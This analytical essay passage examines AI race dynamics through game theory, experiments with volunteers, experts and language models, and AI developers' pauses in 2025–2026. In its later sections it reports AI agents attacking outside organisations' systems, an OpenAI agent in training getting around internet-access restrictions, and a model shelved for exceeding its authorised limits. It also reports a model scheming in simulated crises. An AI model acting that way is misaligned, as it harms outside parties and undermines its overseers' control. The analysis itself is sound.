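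Yoder and Haynes also tested the model in a laboratory. As Kydd predicted, peaceful players recognised each other best when the first-round stakes were intermediate. But they cooperated much less often than the model implies, and low initial trust made cooperation considerably harder. Players remained quite unsure about each other even after the most convincing gestures.

Kydd's main historical example is Mikhail Gorbachev, who in the late 1980s took a series of steps to withdraw from Europe, often without asking for anything in return. An expansionist leader would not have given up so much, so even very suspicious Americans eventually believed him. To reassure its rivals, an AI developer would likewise have to give up more than a reckless company would, but no more than a careful company could bear. Delaying a minor product by a week would prove little, because a company that planned to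 race could easily do the same. Delaying its best model by a year might persuade its rivals but lose its customers.

### Misreading what a rival does

Two actors can lose trust in each other even if both keep their promises. In *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025) distinguish between doubt about a rival's aims, mistakes about what it has done, and uncertainty about what it has seen or believes. In their model, public misperceptions eventually give way to cooperation, but private ones can trap both sides in conflict.

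Suppose a developer rents a large amount of computing power to test an existing model more thoroughly. Its rival notices the purchase, assumes the developer is training a new model, and speeds up. If the developer knows about this mistake, it can recognise that the rival is acting out of fear and explain the purchase. Otherwise, it sees the rival speeding up for no apparent reason and may speed up too.

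The problem is worse when those involved start from different assumptions. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* observes that reasonable hedging by one actor can look like aggression to another. Military planners, intelligence analysts and scientists may judge the same uncertainty differently, even within one government.

### The missile gap

During the missile race of the late 1950s, the Soviet Union had hardly any long-range missiles. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Khrushchev hoped his boasts would convince the Americans they were too far behind to compete and make them give in to Soviet demands. The Americans built faster instead, even though the US Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing the "missile gap".

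By 1961 the Americans had learned that the gap was ten to one in their favour. Learning the truth was enough to restore full safety in the calculation at the start of this section, but the missile race continued, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles. The two countries did not share stakes, so the Americans still valued a lead after learning they had one. The build-up had also gained supporters in the armed forces and industry, who had their own reasons to continue it.

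Fear of a rival's progress also drove the first nuclear weapons programme. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to support atomic research, later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

A weaker country may have good reason to leave its rivals in doubt. Baliga and Sjöström discuss Saddam Hussein, who had weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s but not in the late 1990s, and did not reveal the truth in either period. Admitting he had them might have provoked an attack from a country that feared them, while admitting he had none might have invited one from a country that wanted Iraq's resources. An AI company that is behind could similarly hint at a secret breakthrough to keep its investors, and in doing so frighten its competitors into moving faster.

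Secrecy doesn't always cause a race. South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs between the 1970s and 1990, and Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that its rivals didn't respond with their own programmes because they didn't know how far it had got. They cite countries such as Argentina and Brazil, which could build nuclear weapons but know they are far behind and see no point in racing. Bad information is therefore most dangerous when it makes a rival look stronger than it is, but not so strong that competing seems hopeless.

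Emery-Xu and colleagues also use nuclear history to illustrate the danger of races that a small lead can decide. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Nobody could tell how much extra effort would help, and scientists on several sides went on publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans could predict fairly well when they would have a bomb, and they spent heavily to get it sooner. The researchers expect effort to pay off more reliably when a new technology improves on an existing one. Successive AI models fit that description, which suggests that today's developers are in a position closer to 1942 than to 1939.

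Nuclear history is an imperfect guide, though. Hatz notes that critics of the comparison object that AI is digital and hard to detect. Satellites could photograph missile sites, but they can't show how capable a model is or how well its developer has tested it. Rivals can test the models a company releases, but not the ones it keeps internal. Mistaken estimates of unreleased models could therefore last longer than the belief in a missile gap did.

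### The most optimistic actor decides

Actors that trust each other completely may still disagree about how dangerous a system is. In the RAND model, for example, a country that thinks the added danger is small will accelerate whatever its rival does. A more worried rival that knows this is better off accelerating too, even though it would have preferred that both hold back.

In a 2016 paper, the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a related problem they called the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several well-meaning actors can take a step that affects them all, the actor with the most favourable view of the step decides whether it happens. They compared this to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

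Suppose a defensive system is too dangerous to deploy, and each developer that tests it has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. With one developer, the chance of deployment is 10%. With five that judge independently, the chance that at least one deploys it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, and with ten it is 65%, even though no developer has become more careless. In an assurance game, one developer's deployment may then lead those that judged the system correctly to deploy it as well.

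Developers' judgments are not fully independent, because they use many of the same tests, read the same research, and have staff who move between companies. In the middle row of the next table, each developer has a 10% chance of error. This includes a 5% chance that shared tests mislead everyone, and the rest comes from the developer's own mistakes.

| Source of mistakes | At least one of five deploys | At least one of ten deploys | All five deploy |
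|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer's own tests | 41% | 65% | 0.001% |
| Own tests and shared tests | 28% | 45% | 5% |
| Shared tests only | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Shared mistakes make it less likely that any company deploys a dangerous system, but much more likely that all of them do. Banks that bought defensive tools from all five companies might then find the same fault in every tool and have no sound one to switch to. Independent tests would reduce this danger, but they work best if developers share the results before any of them decides whether to deploy.

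If at least three of the five had to approve deployment and they judged independently, the chance of a mistake would fall to 0.9%. A rule that all five must agree would almost never let a dangerous system through, but it would block 41% of safe systems if each of the five had a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe system dangerous. When those systems are defensive tools, attackers benefit while defenders wait.

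Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that an actor in this position give weight to the group's judgement even if it is confident in its own. A developer about to release a powerful tool could ask why nobody else has done so. If several rivals have a similar tool and have held it back, they have probably seen a danger. If they have not yet built one, the developer can't infer anything about the danger from the fact that they haven't released it. The developer often can't find out whether its rivals have the tool.

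### More rivals and new entrants

Having more rivals also makes it harder for an actor to be confident that the others will hold back. In the assurance game set out earlier, holding back made sense only if an actor was at least 80% sure that its rival would do the same. If there are several rivals and any one of them could spoil the result by racing, the actor must be at least 80% sure that all of them will hold back. If they decide independently, this takes about 89% confidence in each of two rivals, or 95% in each of four. An actor that is only 80% sure of each of four rivals can be only 41% sure that all four will hold back.

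An actor may need less confidence in each rival if the rivals' decisions are linked. If all four would obey the same law, for example, the actor mainly has to judge whether governments will enforce it. But linked rivals can also race together, as four companies that all copy the leader will do if the leader races. A racer that is small or far behind may not matter much, in which case the others can hold back without being sure that it will too.

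People have nevertheless founded AI companies to make the race safer. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a non-profit, partly because they worried about Google's lead in AI. In 2021, former OpenAI employees who wanted more attention to safety founded Anthropic. Both companies are now among the leaders in the race.

Suppose such a newcomer joins a two-team race in the Armstrong model with m = 1 and full enmity, where the chance of disaster was 50%. This third team cares only about a safe outcome, whoever provides it. In equilibrium, it chooses a safety level of 0.68, because with full safety it would hardly ever win. The original teams respond to the added competition by lowering their safety levels from 0.5 to 0.43. The newcomer is the most careful of the three, but it wins only 14% of the time, and the chance of disaster rises to about 54%.

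The comparison changes if another team would have taken the third place anyway. A third team with full enmity would bring all three teams' safety levels down to 0.33, for a 67% chance of disaster, so a careful newcomer that took its place would make the race safer. Founders of such companies often argue this. The argument depends on whether the careful company keeps another one out, which is hard to establish. Its success may instead attract more competitors by showing investors that there is room for them.

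Armstrong and colleagues find one case in which having more teams reduces the risk of disaster. If capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability, a larger field makes a weak and reckless team less likely to win. The benefit is small. With m = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.0% with five teams and 4.7% with two. In most other cases, the researchers recommend encouraging teams to merge.

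OpenAI made a promise of this kind in its 2018 charter. It said it would stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project shared OpenAI's values, was careful about safety, and came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would therefore have to trust its rival before it stopped racing.

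## How people, experts and AI models behave in race experiments

The models in the last two sections assume that actors calculate their best choice, or at least imitate whoever does well. Real people may do neither, so researchers have staged races and crises with paid volunteers, AI specialists and AI models in the competing roles.

### A race between paid volunteers

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han turned the race of Han and colleagues, with its safe and unsafe steps, into an online game. They recruited players through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each player ran an imaginary company and raced against one other player. Both could see the other's past moves, but they had no way to negotiate.

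In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. Unsafe play also earned more points each round. Two safe players earned 1 point each, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If only one played unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6.

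At the end of the race, the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe. For someone who always played unsafe, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players who tied for first faced the same risk, but players who lost faced none.

An average race lasts nine rounds. Two players who are always safe therefore each get 9 points from the rounds and 50 from the prize, for a total of 59. Two who are always unsafe each get 68 multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback. The table gives the average payoffs for players who stick to one choice throughout.

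| Maximum risk | Both safe (R) | Unsafe alone (T) | Both unsafe (P) | Safe alone (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 |

At a maximum risk of 10%, the players face no social dilemma, because two unsafe players get 61.2 each, more than two safe ones. Two safe players get more only when the maximum risk is above 13.2%. At 60% and 90%, the payoffs form an assurance game. By the formula given earlier, when the maximum risk is 60%, a player should stay safe only if at least 68% sure that the other will. When it is 90%, being about 3% sure is enough.

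### What the volunteers did

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance. They expected people to play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and their taste for risk to affect their choices. To measure that taste, they first had each player pick one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70.

Neither prediction came true. From the second round on, players chose unsafe 56% of the time in both groups, and their choice of gamble did not predict how they raced. The groups behaved alike even though the payoffs in the table make safety far more attractive at 90% than at 60%. This may be partly because players could change course. Against a rival who is always safe, a player can take one unsafe step, play safe from then on and win by half a step. In a nine-round race, this gives an average of about 103 points at 60% and 99 at 90%, compared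 with 59 for staying safe, so the incentive to take one unsafe step was nearly the same in both groups.

After seeing these results, the researchers added the 10% group, which played unsafe 64% of the time. Joint unsafe play paid this group more than joint safe play, so its higher rate is not evidence that competition pushed players into a worse outcome. The comparison with the other groups is also weak because the 10% group played later and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group and 43% in the 90% group. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant in regressions that controlled for nationality.

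The findings in the paper's title come from analyses that the researchers had not planned. They used 2,888 decisions by 338 players to see what predicted an unsafe choice. The clearest predictor was an unsafe move by the opponent in the previous round. For players who had just played safe themselves, it multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice by 1.8 (a coefficient of about 0.61), which would raise a 50% chance of playing unsafe to 65%.

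The registered analysis gave a weaker result. Its coefficient was 0.28, which would raise an even chance to only 57%, and it fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). That analysis sensibly allowed some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout, because two reckless players paired by chance will often make unsafe moves one after the other, even if neither is reacting to the other.

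The evidence on falling behind is even weaker. When both players had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about a third higher for each step a player trailed. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.048), and only when the analysis accounted for how the player had begun. Among players who had just played unsafe, the estimate went the other way, with those in front slightly more likely to play unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating these associations as causal, since each choice may depend on everything that happened earlier in the race.

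The experiment also can't show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition, because every player had a rival. A group racing against the clock instead of a rival would have provided a comparison. Some players may have chosen the unsafe option only because it paid more in every round.

Even so, many players took risks that left them worse off on average. In the 90% group, the model predicts that almost everyone will end up playing safe if people reliably imitate whichever strategy does best. The researchers could match the players' actual behaviour only by assuming that people imitate success weakly and often choose at random. Laws or agreements that make safety only slightly more rewarding might therefore change behaviour less than the models in the earlier sections imply.

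### Experts in the role of rivals

Many players of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the race to very powerful AI, worked on AI or were training to, whereas the volunteers had little reason to care about it. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

University courses and student groups accounted for 13 of the games, think tanks and charities for seven, and AI companies for four. Another five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. In at least ten games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance. A typical game had eight to 12 players in four teams. Two teams played the American and Chinese governments, and two played technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent.

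In each turn, all teams decide at the same time what research to pursue and which two policy actions to take, and may keep these decisions secret. A facilitator then works out the consequences, often with dice. If a team deploys the most advanced kind of AI, another roll decides whether the system is safe. Several teams often reached this stage in the same turn, and one unsafe system was enough to ruin the outcome for everyone. If three teams each had an 80% chance of a safe system, all three would be safe only 51% of the time.

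Teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly in only a few games, and usually at least one team with a strong research programme secretly broke the agreement. Teams that left negotiations until the end rarely found terms both governments could accept. Earlier agreements sometimes collapsed when an American election brought in a president of the other party, particularly when a Republican replaced a Democrat. Theft of research was common in all the games, so a rival could suddenly catch up with a team that had kept its promises.

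In quite a few games, the trailing side attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, much as Katzke and Futerman predict. Often the main reason was fear that the winner would permanently impose its values on them, rather than concern about safety. This fear could ruin the outcome even when the leader had been very careful about safety. The facilitators came to believe that each side needs a guarantee that it can keep its own form of government. In the Armstrong model, such a guarantee would lower enmity.

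In nearly every game, the facilitator asked the team about to deploy the most advanced AI whether it wanted to wait because of safety concerns. No team chose to wait, even when its members were people whose jobs involved AI risk. Some teams paused earlier, before building such a system, and those games often ended without disaster.

The game pushed the players towards racing, so the result is weaker support than it seems for the claim that people with shared values will race. Each team had its own victory conditions, which gave the players separate stakes from the start. They also knew the game was about to end. A player at a workshop may want to see what happens when the dice roll, and nobody has to live with the result.

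### How the facilitators shaped the results

Three facilitators ran the 43 sessions, interpreted what happened and wrote the paper with a fourth author. All three had helped to design the game, and they decided outcomes such as whether an attempt to nationalise a company succeeded and how safe an advanced system was. They compared notes regularly, so their impressions were not independent. The fourth author, who had run none of the games, led the session in which they pooled their conclusions. The facilitators had written records for only 17 of the games and had to rely largely on memory for the rest.

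Some of the findings follow from the rules. The designers made companies race ahead unless governments acted early, so it is not surprising that governments usually reacted too late. They also made AI progress faster than they expected it to be in reality, to show players how quickly things might change. In some games with a treaty, the facilitator privately asked each team whether it wanted to comply or cheat, which may have prompted a few players to consider cheating.

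The facilitators also report that players representing China tended to act more consistently to reduce risk than those representing the United States. Most players were young, well-educated people from Europe and North America, so this is better evidence of how they imagine China than of what its government would do. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems and would like other teams to design and run similar games.

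### Language models as advisers

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) built *GT-HARMBENCH*, which tests AI models on 1,535 scenarios in which two parties must each choose between two actions. They started with 1,612 entries from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology database of AI risks. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 picked out 604 that involved strategic choices by several actors and matched each to one or more standard games. It then wrote a scenario for each match, with a payoff for every outcome, and discarded any scenarios it judged unrealistic or unclear.

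In one scenario, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous drones while a rival country faces the same decision. The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended accepting the limits, and Grok 4.1 Fast recommended going ahead with the drones.

The researchers gave the scenarios to 15 models and counted how often the two sides' choices produced the highest total payoff. The same model normally advised both sides. The table shows the results for five of the models in three of the six games. In the third game, chicken, each side does best if only the other gives way, and both get their worst outcome if neither does.

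| Best joint outcome reached | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 84% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 91% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 54% |
| Average of all 15 models | 47% | 57% | 77% |

Across all six games, the models reached the best joint outcome 61% of the time. When different models advised the two sides, the figure was six percentage points lower on average.

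Gemini 3 Flash did roughly what theory predicts for a selfish but trusting player, racing in the prisoner's dilemma and holding back in the assurance game. GPT-5.2's results are harder to explain, because it cooperated less in the assurance game than in the prisoner's dilemma, even though cooperation in the assurance game can be in each side's own interest. An adviser that cared equally about both sides but did not trust the other to cooperate could behave this way. A simpler possibility is that the model chose the option that sounded more cautious, since cooperating in an assurance game leaves a side exposed if the other races.

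### What changed the models' choices

Small changes in presentation had large effects. When Cobben and colleagues added the numerical payoffs to the stories for the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, the share of best joint outcomes fell by almost 11 percentage points. When they removed the stories and left only the numbers, the models chose to race in about 91% of the prisoner's dilemmas. A model that cooperates when given a story about killer drones may therefore race when given the same choice as a table.

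The researchers also tried five ways of helping the two sides cooperate, by adding a paragraph to each scenario. They tested these on six models, which had reached the best joint outcome 62% of the time without help. A trusted mediator who privately advised each side raised that rate to 93%. Binding contracts raised it by only three percentage points. The mediator may have succeeded partly because developers train these models to follow instructions. A government would first have to find a mediator that its rival also trusted.

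In chicken, contracts raised the share of cases in which neither side gave way from 6% to 38%, and messages raised it to 26%. A model that learned the other side would give way often pressed ahead, and so did the other model. Two governments therefore need some idea of which game they are in before they exchange promises.

The test has its own weaknesses. GPT-5.1 chose the risks, wrote the scenarios and judged their quality, although two people who checked a sample of 30 agreed with each other on the type of game in 26. Each scenario is a single decision, so a model cannot punish a rival for cheating or build a reputation. Cobben and colleagues found almost no sign in the models' written reasoning that they had detected the test, but a model might do so without writing it down. Developers have since released newer models, and the tested models differed too much from one another to assume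 that newer ones will behave the same way.

Two other studies put models into longer conflicts. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), eight models played out a dispute over Greenland between allies. They escalated, for example through military posturing or economic pressure, in 10.7% of rounds. When a prompt primed them for coercion, this rose to 28.6%, and all eight models escalated more. Prompts that stressed norms reduced escalation. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes a tournament of simulated nuclear crises in which Claude managed escalation carefully, GPT tended towards wishful thinking and Gemini schemed.

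### From players to governments and companies

Volunteers, experts and models differed on whether danger makes rivals careful. The volunteers played no more safely at a 90% risk than at 60%. The models cooperated far more in chicken, where mutual recklessness is the worst outcome for each side, than in the prisoner's dilemma. But a setback cost a volunteer only a few pounds, and a model lost nothing, so we can infer little from either result about how a government would behave if it feared losing control of its own weapons.

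Experiments with paid volunteers can isolate one cause at a time, because researchers can change a single rule, assign people to groups at random and repeat the experiment. But volunteers choose alone, in two minutes or less, while a company's safety staff, lawyers and investors may disagree for months. This could make the company more careful than a volunteer, or less careful if the people who decide won't bear the losses. Experiments with students would have the same limitation, even if the students knew more about AI.

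Experts can think of moves that simple games don't allow, such as stealing a rival's model or attacking its data centres. Games played by experts are therefore useful for finding ways an agreement might fail, but they are a poor guide to how often it would, because the failure rate in a game depends on its rules, dice and facilitator. Inviting serving ministers or chief executives would help, but they too might behave differently without real stakes.

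*AI Arms and Influence* argues that if researchers can establish where models reason like people, models could become a powerful tool for studying crises, since they can play thousands of games across many scenarios. That is hard to establish when one model holds back in 98% of prisoner's dilemmas and another in 2%. Researchers could start by giving models the same race as the Prolific players and comparing the results.

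The models' behaviour matters if officials ask them for advice, and armed forces already use AI to analyse intelligence and support decisions. Cobben and colleagues' scenarios resemble this situation, because the model recommends an action and somebody else carries it out. A minister who asked whether to limit autonomous drones could get opposite answers from two models, or from the same model depending on whether her staff attached a table of payoffs.

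## What holding back has cost AI developers

AI companies have far more at stake in these choices than the players in an experiment. In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both delayed releases and paused training while competitors kept releasing models. Both companies also had written policies on when they might relax their precautions, and both policies refer to what competitors do.

### Promises that depend on rivals

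OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company handles models that could cause severe harm. Since April 2025, it has allowed OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall danger. OpenAI also promised to remain more protective than the other developer.

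Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) describes an earlier version, which required extra protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical knowledge make biological weapons. If Anthropic could not add them immediately, it had to weaken the model or postpone its release. In February 2026, the company rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

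Conditions like these make sense in an assurance game, where holding back is worthwhile only if rivals are likely to do the same. But while a careful rival can avoid triggering OpenAI's clause, it can trigger Anthropic's just by catching up. Anthropic's policy therefore offers the least protection when the race is close. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, that is also when the winner takes the fewest precautions, if everyone knows how capable the teams are. The weakness of OpenAI's clause is that if every company adopted it, all of them could lower their safeguards to just above the level of the least careful one.

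According to an analysis from Fudan University, Anthropic proposed a broader pause in June 2026, on the condition that well-resourced developers in several countries all stopped together and could verify that the others had. A critic writing in Tech Trenches, a technology blog, called this a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse. He may be right about the rivals, but a company that sincerely wanted to stop and feared stopping alone would make the same offer, so the offer is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives.

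### A week, then four months

In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then nearly ready for release, might help someone build biological weapons. Competitors were hurrying to present their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He ordered further tests, which took almost a week and showed that the model was less capable than his staff had feared. He later called the delay painful, according to Infobae, which drew on reporting by Bloomberg.

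The companies held back more in 2026, and for longer.

| Company and date | What it held back | For how long | What rivals did meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from February | General release of Mythos | Four months | Meta released Muse Spark and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 |
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks, and longer for its largest run | Anthropic paused some training too |
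| Anthropic, August | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks | OpenAI paused some training too |
| OpenAI, from September | Much of the work on its most capable models, and the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Until a newer Astra appeared on 17 November, in the case of the release | Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, and Google several Gemini 4 models |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | OpenAI released a newer Astra and Google released Gemini 4 Neon |

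The largest loss Anthropic has claimed from holding back came from delaying Mythos. The company had models of this class in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Amodei wrote that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026). He was answering a critic with a list of nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer, so he had reason to stress the sacrifice.

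How much Anthropic gave up depends on how far ahead it was. In Anthropic's own tests, reported in R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured*, Mythos Preview scored 77.8% on a hard programming test, compared with 57.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. On difficult science questions, it barely beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 94.5% to 94.3%. The blogger pointestimate argues in *How good is Mythos?* that OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.5, tied with Mythos Preview on all of the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests, though others think it did so only on the narrower ones. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, compared the models on Epoch's index and concluded that Claude had moved from well behind OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead. In *Claude Mythos #3*, thezvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that this comparison meant much, though thezvi himself guesses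 that it does. If Naam is right, Anthropic had a smaller lead to lose than Amodei's remark suggests.

Anthropic may also have been unable to sell Mythos widely in April. R&D World suggests that scarce computing power was part of the reason for the restriction. Claude's website had been available 98.73% of the time over the previous 90 days, or down for about 27 hours. A company that struggles to serve its existing customers gives up fewer sales by withholding a large new model.

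The restriction also spared Anthropic the hardest part of the dilemma, because it gave up sales without leaving its partners in Project Glasswing undefended. They could use Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws from April, while everyone else had to wait until June. In October, Anthropic said that the Chinese open model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting flaws. The partners therefore had at most about six months to make repairs before attackers could download a similar model, and other customers had at most about four.

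The restriction also did not stop Anthropic's researchers from using their best models. By the summer the company had another model, known only as Model 2, which it did not release. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, while Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. He suggests that Anthropic may have withheld Model 2 because it was too specialised or too dangerous, or because releasing it would have helped other companies move faster. Delaying training puts a developer's technical lead at risk. Withholding a trained model loses it customers but may protect that lead, since rivals cannot train their own models on the withheld model's outputs.

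### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in the summer of 2026, after their models attacked outside organisations' systems. OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). A few days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training unreleased models for several weeks, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

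The two pauses probably overlapped, in which case neither company lost much ground to the other. They would have reached something like mutual restraint (R) by accident, because each was dealing with its own incident. OpenAI restarted its largest run before the public knew that Anthropic had paused anything. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after the restart.

The next pause went further. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. The company then said it would stop all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it was confident in additional safeguards, the Press Trust of India reported. On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised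 limits in internal tests.

OpenAI's competitors kept releasing models. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). OpenAI released its newer model, Astra, on 17 November, so its customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer for an improved version than if GPT-6.1 had come out in October. For the last eight days of that wait, OpenAI's best public model scored slightly below Anthropic's new Fable 5.2 on the FrontierSWE programming test.

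Some of this loss came from the model's faults rather than the decision to hold it back. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra in October, it would have been selling a system that sometimes exceeded its authority, and another break-in could have driven away more customers than a few weeks' delay did. These cases are therefore weak evidence of what a company would lose by withholding a model that had passed its own tests.

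### Anthropic's six weeks

In November 2026, Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. Amodei announced on 30 November that pretraining would start in January, at least six weeks late. He said no incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by then.

Anthropic used the time to protect the model's weights against theft and to work on alignment, meaning methods for making a model behave as its developers intend. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security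 problems in its internal systems. The staff transfers may delay Anthropic's capabilities work by more than the six weeks, because staff who are still on security projects in January won't be working on capabilities.

Smaller-scale research continued. According to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, Amodei wrote in a footnote to his essay that this research would recover part of the lost time, but far from all of it. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. Its customers had already received Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

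The company adopted a second restriction at the same time. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable, but may use it for safety work. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei sees this as a small first step towards a limit on AI that builds its own successors.

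How much such a rule slows research depends on how often new models arrive. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If a new model arrives every six weeks and speeds up research by 10% compared with the one before it, researchers who use the older model during the two-week wait lose that 10% for a third of the time, or about 3% of their speed overall. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would slow research much more. At the same rate of new models, researchers would never be allowed to use the newest one, because its successor would arrive before the wait ended.

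### Twice as fast as before

Anthropic announced these restrictions while its research was speeding up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the company's internal data and interviewed its staff between 12 August and 29 October 2026. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with considerable uncertainty.

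At twice its old pace, Anthropic could stop work entirely for six weeks and still make 92 weeks' worth of old-pace progress in the remaining 46 weeks of the year. At the bottom of METR's range, it would make about 60 weeks' worth, which is still more than the 52 it would have made at the old pace without stopping.

This comparison with the past doesn't show how Anthropic would fare against its rivals. If they don't slow down, a six-week stop shortens its lead by up to six weeks, however fast everyone is moving. And if they have sped up as much as Anthropic has, which METR did not study, they make twice as much progress in those six weeks as they would have a year earlier.

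METR's estimate has several weaknesses. The tasks it covers are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said publishing it would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to move faster. He may well be right, but without that evidence outsiders must largely rely on METR's judgment of how fast the leading company is moving.

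Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its Responsible Scaling Policy (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own assessment.

### Whether restraint spreads

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that holding back has benefits that a count of lost weeks leaves out. In his strategy, which he calls a "race to the top", Anthropic shows that a responsible practice is possible, and its competitors adopt it to avoid losing staff, customers or public approval. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of such a practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few people have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

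In the Armstrong model, talent gained in this way would make safety less of a competitive disadvantage. But Amodei's evidence is his own recollection, and he cannot know what the other companies would have done anyway. In his response to the essay, thezvi adds that job candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give competitors a false idea of the practice's importance.

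Amodei also admits that a company has more influence on others when it leads, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. thezvi objects that Anthropic is therefore racing to superintelligence in order to run a race to the top. He thinks this isn't worth doing if even the most careful company's precautions are inadequate, especially since Amodei concedes that a company can influence others from second place.

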